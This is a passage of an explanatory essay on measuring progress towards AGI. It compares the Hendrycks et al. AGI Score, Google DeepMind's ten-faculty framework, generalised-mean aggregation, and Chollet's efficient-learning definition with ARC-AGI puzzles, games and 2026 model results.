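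Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested language models under new conditions. In one kind of puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change pqrs in the same way. The usual answer is pqrt. GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on puzzles like this. Mitchell and Lewis then changed the order of the alphabet and told the solver the new order. If m now follows s, the answer becomes pqrm. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. Because the researchers tested people on the same changes, they avoided the comparison with idealised humans that Buckner warns about.

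Sometimes the new condition is a change in the subject's brain. Drake University's *Relational learning* reports that pigeons solve transitive inference problems in more than one way. Damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, impaired only the pigeons that weren't relying on how often each option had brought a reward. Two birds with the same score before the damage could therefore score differently after it.

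Researchers can add the word "functional" to the name of an ability when they know what an animal does but not how. Adult meerkats bring injured prey to their pups and do this less as the pups grow. Researchers call this functional teaching, because it does the job of teaching whether or not the adults know what the pups have yet to learn. Rane and colleagues suggest similar labels for AI, such as "functional theory of mind" for a model that passes tests about other people's beliefs.

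The label accurately describes what researchers know, but a user can't predict from it when the behaviour will stop working. How much that matters depends on the job. A factory that sorts the same twelve parts under the same lamp every day can safely use a program that relies on texture. But people want AGI partly for tasks that nobody has thought of yet, so its testers can't assume that conditions will stay the same.

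## Two lists of human abilities: the AGI Score and Google DeepMind's ten faculties

A checklist could still be a good way to define AGI if its tests were better than the ones given to Clever Hans, which would have credited him with four subjects he didn't know. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists ten human abilities and combines an AI system's marks on them into an "AGI Score" from 0% to 100%. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also list ten, which they call faculties, but they report a separate result for each and no total. The two lists come from different kinds of research, which affects what each one leaves out.

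### The theory behind the AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth of its abilities and how well it performs each one. To turn this definition into a list of tests, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human mental abilities, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll.

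The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with Spearman's *g* at the top, broad abilities such as working memory and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow ones, such as induction, at the bottom. Psychologists arrived at this arrangement by giving many tests to many people and using factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. Suppose people who are good at repeating strings of digits are usually good at repeating nonsense words too, and are slightly more likely than others to be good at folding puzzles. The strong link suggests a broad ability behind both kinds of repeating, and the weak link to the puzzles is the sort of evidence that supports *g*. The theory draws on more than a century of such studies, and almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give one-on-one now follow it to some extent.

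Each of the ten abilities in the AGI Score is worth 10 points out of 100. For each ability, the table gives a sample task and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
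| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a 14-day trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
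| Visual processing | Say which flat shape can't be folded into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 has a jagged profile, with some very high scores and some very low ones. It got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a deficit that Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia.

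They warn that a system's strengths can hide gaps like this. A programmer can paste a whole codebase into a model's working memory so that the model seems to know the project, and a model that tends to invent facts can look them up on the web instead. The paper calls these workarounds "capability contortions". Pasting everything in takes a lot of computation, and it stops working when a task depends on weeks of accumulated context. Still, a workaround may be good enough for years if the job stays within its limits.

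### What the marks mean

The AGI Score has no fixed set of questions. The paper describes the tasks and gives examples, and anyone can test a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. A developer therefore can't raise the score just by training on one dataset, and graders can reword questions to check whether a model has memorised the answers. But two graders may give the same system different marks.

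The marks are also coarse. GPT-5 got 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts because it invented them frequently, but it also gave many true answers. A zero here means something like "well below the standard", not that the ability is completely absent.

A perfect score is harder to get than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. The sample questions cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the main goals of the Congress of Vienna, and few graduates could answer all three. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, which is more than having a degree. They report no human scores, so it's unclear whether a typical graduate would get 95% or 75%. Burnell and colleagues say that earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons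 with human performance.

Scores for newer models are hard to find. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so its 57% score is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

The total also depends on how the list divides up the mind. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are all things people learn at school, and GPT-5 is excellent at all three. If they counted as one ability instead of three, GPT-5 would average 47% over eight abilities. If the two kinds of long-term memory counted as one instead, it would average 61% over nine. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is one option among many and say they chose it to prioritize breadth.

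### Adding or multiplying

Adding up the scores for each ability lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system with an AGI Score of 90% but zero for memory storage, which would look nearly complete but be badly impaired in practice. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. This comparison is an argument against their own total, because the total can be high even when an essential ability is missing.

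One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. With GPT-5's marks as percentages, the product is

$$90 \times 100 \times 100 \times 70 \times 40 \times 0 \times 40 \times 40 \times 60 \times 30 = 0$$

so the geometric mean is zero as well. The mean of the same ten numbers is 57%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a mind is only general if it is competent in every essential area, and treats both calculations as cases of one formula, the generalised mean:

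$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *s* stands for each score, *n* is the number of scores, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as *p* falls further, it approaches the lowest score. The table applies the formula to GPT-5 and to a successor that Fourati imagines, which gets 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical.

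| Rule | *p* | GPT-5 | With 30% for memory storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1 | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0% | 49% |
| Lowest score | −∞ | 0% | 30% |

The same improvement adds three points to the arithmetic mean and 54 to the geometric mean, so whether someone reports slow progress or a breakthrough depends on which mean they track.

Fourati prefers to average the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. These figures use an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5. Fourati finds 24% more believable than 58% because GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of visual puzzles. This is weak support because the two percentages are on unrelated scales, and an easier set of puzzles would have made a different average look right.

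The stricter rules also need more precise scores than these. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, not 0%, after replacing zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation from breaking down. The result depends heavily on that number. With the published scores, replacing the zero with 1% gives a geometric mean of 39%, and replacing it with 0.0001% gives 15%. Hendrycks and colleagues describe memory storage as scoring "near 0%", and no one grading by hand could tell 1% from 0.0001%.

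Another difficulty is that each of the ten scores is itself a total. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning combines full marks for deduction and planning with zero for adapting to unstated rules. If multiplying is right for the ten abilities, it's hard to see why it would be wrong for their parts. But GPT-5 has at least one zero among the parts of seven of the ten abilities, so multiplying the parts would give it zero in those seven, including reasoning. A tester who divides the abilities more finely will find more zeros.

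Multiplying can also give absurd results for people. A professor who has been blind from birth would score zero for visual processing, so her geometric mean would be zero. Most people would say she has general intelligence but lacks one sense. Someone who could store no new memories would also score zero, but would struggle with almost any job. A sensible rule would treat these two zeros differently, but both formulas treat all ten abilities alike.

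The choice of rule doesn't affect which systems count as AGI under the definition. No score can exceed 100%, so the mean reaches 100% only if every score does, in which case the geometric mean and the lowest score are also 100%. The rules differ only in how far from AGI they place a system that falls short. The mean reasonably measures how much of the list a system covers, which is one meaning of "general". It can't show whether someone could rely on the system for a job that needs the whole list. The ten separate scores are more useful for that than any total, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing them as well as the total.

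### Abilities that everyone shares

A deeper problem is that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how people differ, so, like *g*, it doesn't capture abilities tested by tasks that everyone passes. For example, healthy adults all know where to look for a ball that has rolled behind a wall, so factor analysis cannot detect this ability, although everyone needs it. A machine can easily lack it. The entries in the Animal-AI competition failed most of the object permanence tests.

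Hendrycks and colleagues partly make up for this by including tasks that almost any adult could do, such as judging whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, or whether the events in a video are physically possible. But they had to think of these tasks themselves. An ability that all healthy adults have is easy to overlook, and the theory provides no way to identify the ones still missing.

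Relying on differences between people also makes the tests less informative about machines. People who do well at one ability tend to do well at others, so a psychologist can test a few and make a fair guess at the rest. An adult who can solve calculus problems can almost always remember what someone said this morning, so nobody checks. But GPT-5 got full marks for calculus and none for this kind of memory. Each of a machine's abilities therefore needs its own test, and each part of an ability might too.

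The main defence of the theory is that it has been tested more than any other. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "the most empirically validated model of human intelligence", and an improvised list would probably have worse gaps, so it is a good starting point. However, psychologists validated these tests for use on people, whose scores predict things such as school results. Nobody has shown that the same scores predict what an AI system will do at work.

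Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". A person who can't move is no less intelligent, so the principle is sound. But they don't apply it consistently, because they give marks for reaction time, a natural-sounding voice and moving a mouse pointer quickly, which all depend partly on equipment. GPT-5 lost most of its marks for speed because it was slow with images and sound, and it might have kept some of them on a faster computer.

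### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind published an earlier framework, Levels of AGI, in 2023. It rated the breadth of a system's abilities separately from its performance, and based the performance levels on the percentage of people the system could outperform. Deep Blue, for example, would rank near the top for performance but have almost no breadth. Burnell and colleagues wrote their 2026 framework to make progress towards AGI easier to measure, and began with a list of what to test.

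| Faculty | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Perception | Taking in images, sounds and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience, study or instruction |
| Memory | Keeping information over time, and forgetting what is out of date |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
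| Metacognition | Knowing one's own limits and noticing one's own errors |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting habits and switching between tasks |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions to problems in a particular domain |
| Social cognition | Reading social cues, understanding other people and responding suitably |

The last two combine several of the others. Solving a problem, for instance, can take perception, memory, planning and reasoning.

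The list draws on experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients, as well as tests of individual differences. Studies of patients can reveal abilities that all healthy people share, because these are easier to notice when someone loses them. For example, people with amnesia have trouble learning facts but can still learn some skills through practice, which suggests that these are separate kinds of learning. A survey of healthy adults might have missed this distinction. The full version of the list also includes object permanence, as part of solving everyday physical problems.

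Burnell and colleagues don't claim the list is final. They expect some human faculties to be irrelevant to machines, and point out that machines already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distances with lasers. They hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

### Ten percentiles and no total

The framework tests a system in three stages.

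1. Testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers, and an independent group should check them. They should vary in format and in how hard people find them.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks, with the same instructions and the same tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education, which is roughly a high-school diploma in the United States.
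3. Testers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty, and present the ten percentiles as a profile.

Suppose one system is at the 99th percentile on nine faculties and the 20th on memory, while another is at the 55th percentile on all ten. The first has the higher average, about 91 compared with 55, and might be the better choice for drafting one contract. But its memory is below the median person's, so it fails a rule that requires at least the median on every faculty, while the second system passes. A profile shows both the first system's high scores and its weak memory, so a manager who wants an assistant for a year-long project can see that this system would lose track of it.

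Most people would fail the median rule. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, one in 11 would be. A system that passes is therefore more evenly capable than most people in the sample. Burnell and colleagues say only that it would likely perform well in many real-world contexts. Even for a system at the 99th percentile on all ten, they want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

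Percentiles can mislead when people's scores hardly differ. If 95 out of 100 people answer all 20 questions on an easy test correctly, a system that gets 19 right can't be above the 5th percentile. On a hard test where people's scores are spread out, one wrong answer might lower its rank by only a few places. A percentile gives a system's rank among people, so it's best to read it alongside the raw score.

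The framework still has to combine some scores, because each faculty needs a single score before it can have a percentile. The simplest method is to average the scores on the tasks within a faculty, but a system that planned superbly and couldn't resist a habit might then get a respectable result for executive functions. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a statistical model which estimates ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers could do better than an average. They also want testers to report how uncertain each estimate is, partly because a system can give very different results when it repeats the same task.

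### Tools, text and real work

An AI product usually combines a model with instructions, tools and a test setup, which is the software through which the model receives a task and acts. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system because developers often don't disclose its parts and users never use the model on its own. They admit that this has an odd consequence: changing the software around a model changes how intelligent it seems. They compare this to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because they were given a calculator.

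Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches. Burnell and colleagues require, at minimum, that the human sample have the same tools. That makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory, because the people will be searching too. Whether to allow a tool has to depend on the faculty being tested, so a tester who wants to measure memory should remove the search engine for both the system and the people.

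Text raises another difficulty because language models take it in directly, as tokens, while people have to see, hear or feel it. Models don't have to pick out letters on a page, but taking in tokens also causes errors, for example in spelling. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. This sets a clear standard for comprehension but leaves open how much credit a system should get for taking in text directly, a sense that people don't have.

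The largest gap in the evidence concerns the link between the faculties and useful work. It's plausible that a system that can't plan will struggle with long projects, and that one with poor social understanding will negotiate badly. Burnell and colleagues think there are good theoretical reasons to expect such links, but say they still have to be demonstrated. In the meantime, they advise anyone who deploys a system to test it on the actual job as well as on the faculties. If a system did the job well despite a low score for attention, that would be evidence against the hypothesis that all ten faculties matter.

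### The tests so far

The paper profiles only hypothetical systems, because several of the faculties lacked good tests. To get better tests, Burnell and colleagues launched a competition in March 2026 on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. Entrants had a month to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition, with prizes totaling $200,000.

*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes an entry that tests planning through staff rotas. The model has to assign employees to shifts under a set of constraints, and a standard optimisation program works out the best possible rota, so the entrant could score each answer from 0 to 100 instead of just right or wrong. The rotas range from 105 slots to 3,360. These were the top four models:

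| Model | Small rotas | Medium | Large | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the worst of the four on small and medium rotas but the second best on large ones, a difference the average doesn't show. A program can generate new rotas endlessly, so memorised answers are little help, and the difficulty is easy to adjust. But a rota with thousands of slots also tests whether a model can keep track of its position in a very long answer, so a low score might not reflect poor planning. Many people would surely do badly with 3,360 slots, but the scores measure distance from a perfect rota and can't be converted to percentiles until people have tried the same task.

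An entry on metacognition, *Prajna-Bench* (2026), gave seven models 100 items each in three separate runs. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.58, and the worst, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.30. Without human scores, we can't tell whether 0.58 is above or below the human median. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* is an account by a member of a team that won a prize for a test of executive functions.

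Google DeepMind's next public test, a set of 544 prompts, was about reliability. Kelly (2026) introduced it in November in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, it checks whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, not just once, and it offered $50,000 in prizes to people who could find tasks that the best models still fail. This is a much stricter standard than it might seem, because a model that is right 95% of the time on a question has only about a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row. This kind of test also suits abilities that all adults share, because people hardly ever fail such questions, so a machine's occasional failures stand out.

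### What each list leaves out

The two lists overlap in memory, reasoning, vision, hearing and language. The table shows where they differ most.

| | AGI Score | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School learning | 30 points of 100 | Spread over several faculties |
| Speed | 10 points | Outside the ten, because it depends partly on hardware |
| Learning | Mostly within memory storage | A faculty with six kinds of learning |
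| Metacognition | No separate marks | A faculty |
| Social abilities | 2 points for theory of mind, and parts of other abilities | A faculty that includes cooperation, negotiation and persuasion |
| Movement | Left out | Part of generation |
| Touch and smell | Left out | Mentioned, but not in detail |

Google DeepMind's list gives much more weight to learning and to dealing with other people than the AGI Score does. It names learning by watching others as a separate ability, but the AGI Score doesn't. If Herrmann and colleagues are right that human breadth comes largely from culture, this omission is serious, because a system could get full marks without being able to learn a trade by watching a master. Metacognition matters for a more practical reason, which is that a system that can detect when it is likely to be wrong can ask for help, and its owner can trust it with more work.

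The AGI Score has the advantage of being finished. Graders have applied it to two models and published every mark, so critics can dispute individual marks. Google DeepMind's protocol is better designed, but it needs hundreds of private tasks and a large human sample before it can produce a full profile.

Animals have some form of most of the faculties on Google DeepMind's list. Scrub jays remember what they hid and when, many species can make transitive inferences, and a mouse lemur that goes round to the open end of a cylinder is resisting the urge to grab at the food inside. A tester could in principle profile a jay on these faculties, as long as the tasks didn't use words. The AGI Score wouldn't work for this, because it reserves 30 points for school learning and most of its other sample tasks are questions in English. A jay and a chimpanzee would both score close to zero, despite their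 very different minds.

One task on Hendrycks and colleagues' list does resemble the animal experiments. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by an unexplained rule, such as matching their colours, and is told only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning. This is close to reversal learning, the task with the strongest link to the general factor in Deaner's comparison of primate species. GPT-5 scored zero on this part of the list, which is worth one point out of 100.

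## Generality as efficient learning: Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI

Adapting to unstated rules is a very small part of the AGI Score, but François Chollet, an AI researcher then working at Google, built his definition of intelligence around this kind of ability. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it gets and how far the new task departs from both. By this definition, an apprentice who can make any dish after watching it made twice is more intelligent than a home cook who has practised sixty dishes.

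### How to buy skill

Chollet rejects skill as a measure of intelligence because developers can make a program more skilled without making it more intelligent, either by building in knowledge or by adding data. An engineer who works out how to solve an IQ puzzle and writes the solution as a program has used her own intelligence, and the program can't do anything else. With extensive enough recordings, a program could play almost any video game well by finding the recorded situation closest to the current one and using the response stored for it.

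Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could play only a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found strategies that reliably beat it.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things instead. A chess program may play well because its developers built in the skill, without giving it a general ability to learn. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure for anyone who just wants a chess program. To measure broader abilities, he wants to test systems on tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, since otherwise the developers could solve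 the tasks themselves and build in the solutions.

### The formula

Chollet also gives a mathematical version. Slightly simplified, it is

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| T | A task within the chosen scope, such as the things people can learn |
| ω, θ | The value of the task, and the skill level that counts as solving it |
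| C, p | A course of training that gets the system to that level, and its probability |
| P | Priors: the share of the solution that the system starts with |
| E | Experience: the relevant new information it gets from training, relative to the length of the solution |
| GD | Generalisation difficulty: the share of the solution that neither the training nor the starting system supplies |

Chollet defines the last three quantities using the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter do in their measure. Suppose the shortest program for a task is 100 bits long. A quick learner starts with 20 of those bits and gets 30 from training, so it has to work out the other 50 by itself. A slow learner starts with the same 20 but needs to see the material several times, and each repeat counts as new experience if the learner hadn't already absorbed the material. A third system has 90 of the bits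 built in.

| System | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pre-programmed | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

All three end up able to do the task. The pre-programmed system scores lowest because its built-in knowledge raises P and also leaves it less to work out. (Chollet's text describes generalisation difficulty as the share that training explains, but his formula gives the share that training leaves unexplained, which is what his argument needs.)

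Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, for the same reason that nobody can compute universal intelligence. Oddly, a machine that could already do every human job would also score close to zero on those jobs, because it would have nothing left to learn. Chollet accepts this because he regards skill as a product of intelligence, not as intelligence itself. But an employer would care a great deal about such a machine, so the formula can't replace a measure of what systems can already do. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, makes a milder objection. It accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it.

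The scope is also a matter of choice. Chollet agrees with LeCun that human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms at finding the longest. He still chooses human tasks as the scope because he thinks they are the only range researchers can meaningfully test at present. Goldfeder and colleagues call his definition inconsistent because of this concession.

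### What babies and chicks know

A fair comparison of learning speed requires a similar starting point. Chollet therefore excludes language, arrows, pictures of cats and anything else that people have to learn from their culture, and allows only knowledge that humans may be born with. He takes his list from the work of the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke on "core knowledge". It has four parts:

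- Objects hold together, continue to exist when hidden, and affect each other by contact.
- Some things are agents, which pursue goals.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

Much of the evidence comes from measuring how long babies look, since they tend to look longer at what is new or surprising. In 1983, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. The babies later looked longer at two short rods than at one long one, which suggests they had seen the moving rod as a single object. In 1992, Karen Wynn hid a doll behind a screen and added a second doll while five-month-olds watched. The babies looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal one doll than when it revealed two.

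Researchers can test chicks within days of hatching, after very little experience. Rosa Rugani and colleagues reared chicks with a few identical objects, which they came to treat as companions. At three or four days old, the chicks watched three of the objects disappear behind one screen and two behind another, and tended to go to the screen that hid more. Chollet thinks that other species, especially primates, share most core knowledge with humans.

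Psychologists disagree about whether human babies are born with this knowledge, since a four-month-old could have learned it after birth. When Alan Slater and colleagues gave newborns the rod test in 1990, the newborns looked longer at the single rod, as if they had seen two pieces. Eloisa Valenza and colleagues later got the opposite result from newborns with a different kind of motion, so the newborns in the earlier study may have failed because of limits in how they see movement. The number results are also in dispute. Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks argued in 2002 that Wynn's babies might have looked longer at one doll just because they had already seen one doll.

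Chollet admits that his list of humans' starting knowledge is uncertain. If babies instead learn about objects in their first few months, his puzzles would still be usable, because every adult who takes the test has that knowledge. But humans would look like less efficient learners, because some of what he counts as starting knowledge would have come from experience.

### One puzzle

Chollet's paper introduced a set of 1,000 puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second, with every cell correct. In one puzzle, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Here is a version cut down to a single row, where R is red and B is blue:

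| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example 1 | R · · · B | · · · R B |
| Example 2 | R · B · · | · R B · · |
| Test | · B · · R | ? |

"Move red three cells to the right" fits example 1 but not example 2. "Move red to the right until it touches blue" fits both examples but fails the test, because blue is now on the left. "Move red towards blue until they touch" gives the right answer, · B R · ·. Most people see this at once, probably because they think of the red cell as an object heading for something. The puzzle also illustrates generalisation difficulty, since a rule can fit all the examples and still fail the test, so Chollet doesn't expect a program to do well by always picking the simplest rule that fits.

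Chollet listed several weaknesses of ARC in 2019. He had not measured how much generalisation each puzzle required, or shown that success predicted anything outside the test. With only 1,000 puzzles, the test might also allow shortcuts, and he planned competitions to find them. The winner of the first, in 2020, solved about 20% by brute force, trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, credits the later breakthrough to models that reason step by step before they answer, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3.

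The foundation released harder grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. They take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the originals. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

### Right answers from other rules

A solver can also get the right grid with a rule that the designer didn't intend. Mitchell and colleagues looked for such rules with ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles that each focus on one concept, such as inside and outside. If the inside shape always happens to be the smallest, "choose the smallest shape" works just as well as the intended rule.

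In 2025, they tested models including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the models answered correctly, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The models' other correct answers often came with rules about surface features of the grids. Scores alone therefore made these models look more similar to people than they were. The result is limited because a model's stated rule may differ from whatever produced its answer, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

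### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, which resembles a maze with guards, the player must discover how to move, what the guards do, how they patrol and where to go. The first level is easy enough to work as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

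The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level, the foundation takes roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, divides this by the AI's number and squares the result. If people need 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

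When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. The foundation dropped games that didn't meet this threshold. Because the threshold was only two in ten, a typical person would fail some of the remaining games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester would score 48%. The estimate appears alongside results on the 25 public games, which are easier than the 110 private ones.

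The first AI scores were extremely low, even compared with 48%. The table shows how they changed. The standard setup is the same for every company's models, while the adapted setup uses software features that the model's developer designed.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
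| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

Progress was slow at first. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% by July, and GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score less than six months after the test's release.

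ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote itself notes in a shorthand it had invented, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to record the state of a game and plan its moves. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

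### The same model with a different memory

The dispute about setups began with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was puzzled that a model which had solved an open problem in mathematics did so badly at simple games. It found that the standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves were deleted too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

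ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific features keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. It also had evidence that scores achieved with special software can be misleading. Duke University researchers had built a setup while working on a few of the public games. Using it, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers presumably supplied much of the intelligence behind the 97% score.

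That objection is weaker against OpenAI's two settings. They contain no strategies for these games, OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products, and they raised GPT-6 Astra's score across the private games. They also bring the test closer to the one people took, without a scratch pad but able to remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score, though it still thinks a future AGI should succeed in the standard setup.

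The two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, it scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 98.6% in the adapted one. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The standard score therefore seems to depend heavily on how well a model keeps itself informed through notes, which is a useful skill but not the same as learning a game quickly.

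The choice of setup can change which model looks more intelligent. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup, while GPT-6.2 Astra has the only perfect score in the adapted one. Chollet's definition doesn't settle which setup to use, because it measures the efficiency of a "system" without specifying whether that means the model alone or the model with its memory software. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product. This is the right approach for predicting what users will get, so the adapted score is more relevant for that purpose.

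### What a perfect score leaves out

When ARC Prize launched the games, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It repeated this after GPT-6 Astra's result, saying "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover a small part of that range, since they have fixed rules and definite goals, which many real tasks lack. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus calls the result impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

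The score also measures efficiency only by the number of moves. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. The model needed fewer moves than people but cost much more, though AI prices fall quickly, so this comparison may not last.

More fundamentally, the score ignores P, the knowledge a system has before its first move. Chollet wrote in 2019 that researchers shouldn't use this kind of test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. A large language model has learned from far more text than anyone could read, including a great deal about games. Its score shows that it can learn these games from very few moves, a major achievement that was out of reach at the start of 2026. But the score doesn't show how efficiently the model turned its prior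 knowledge into that ability, so it doesn't measure intelligence as Chollet defines it.

### Can a test stay new?

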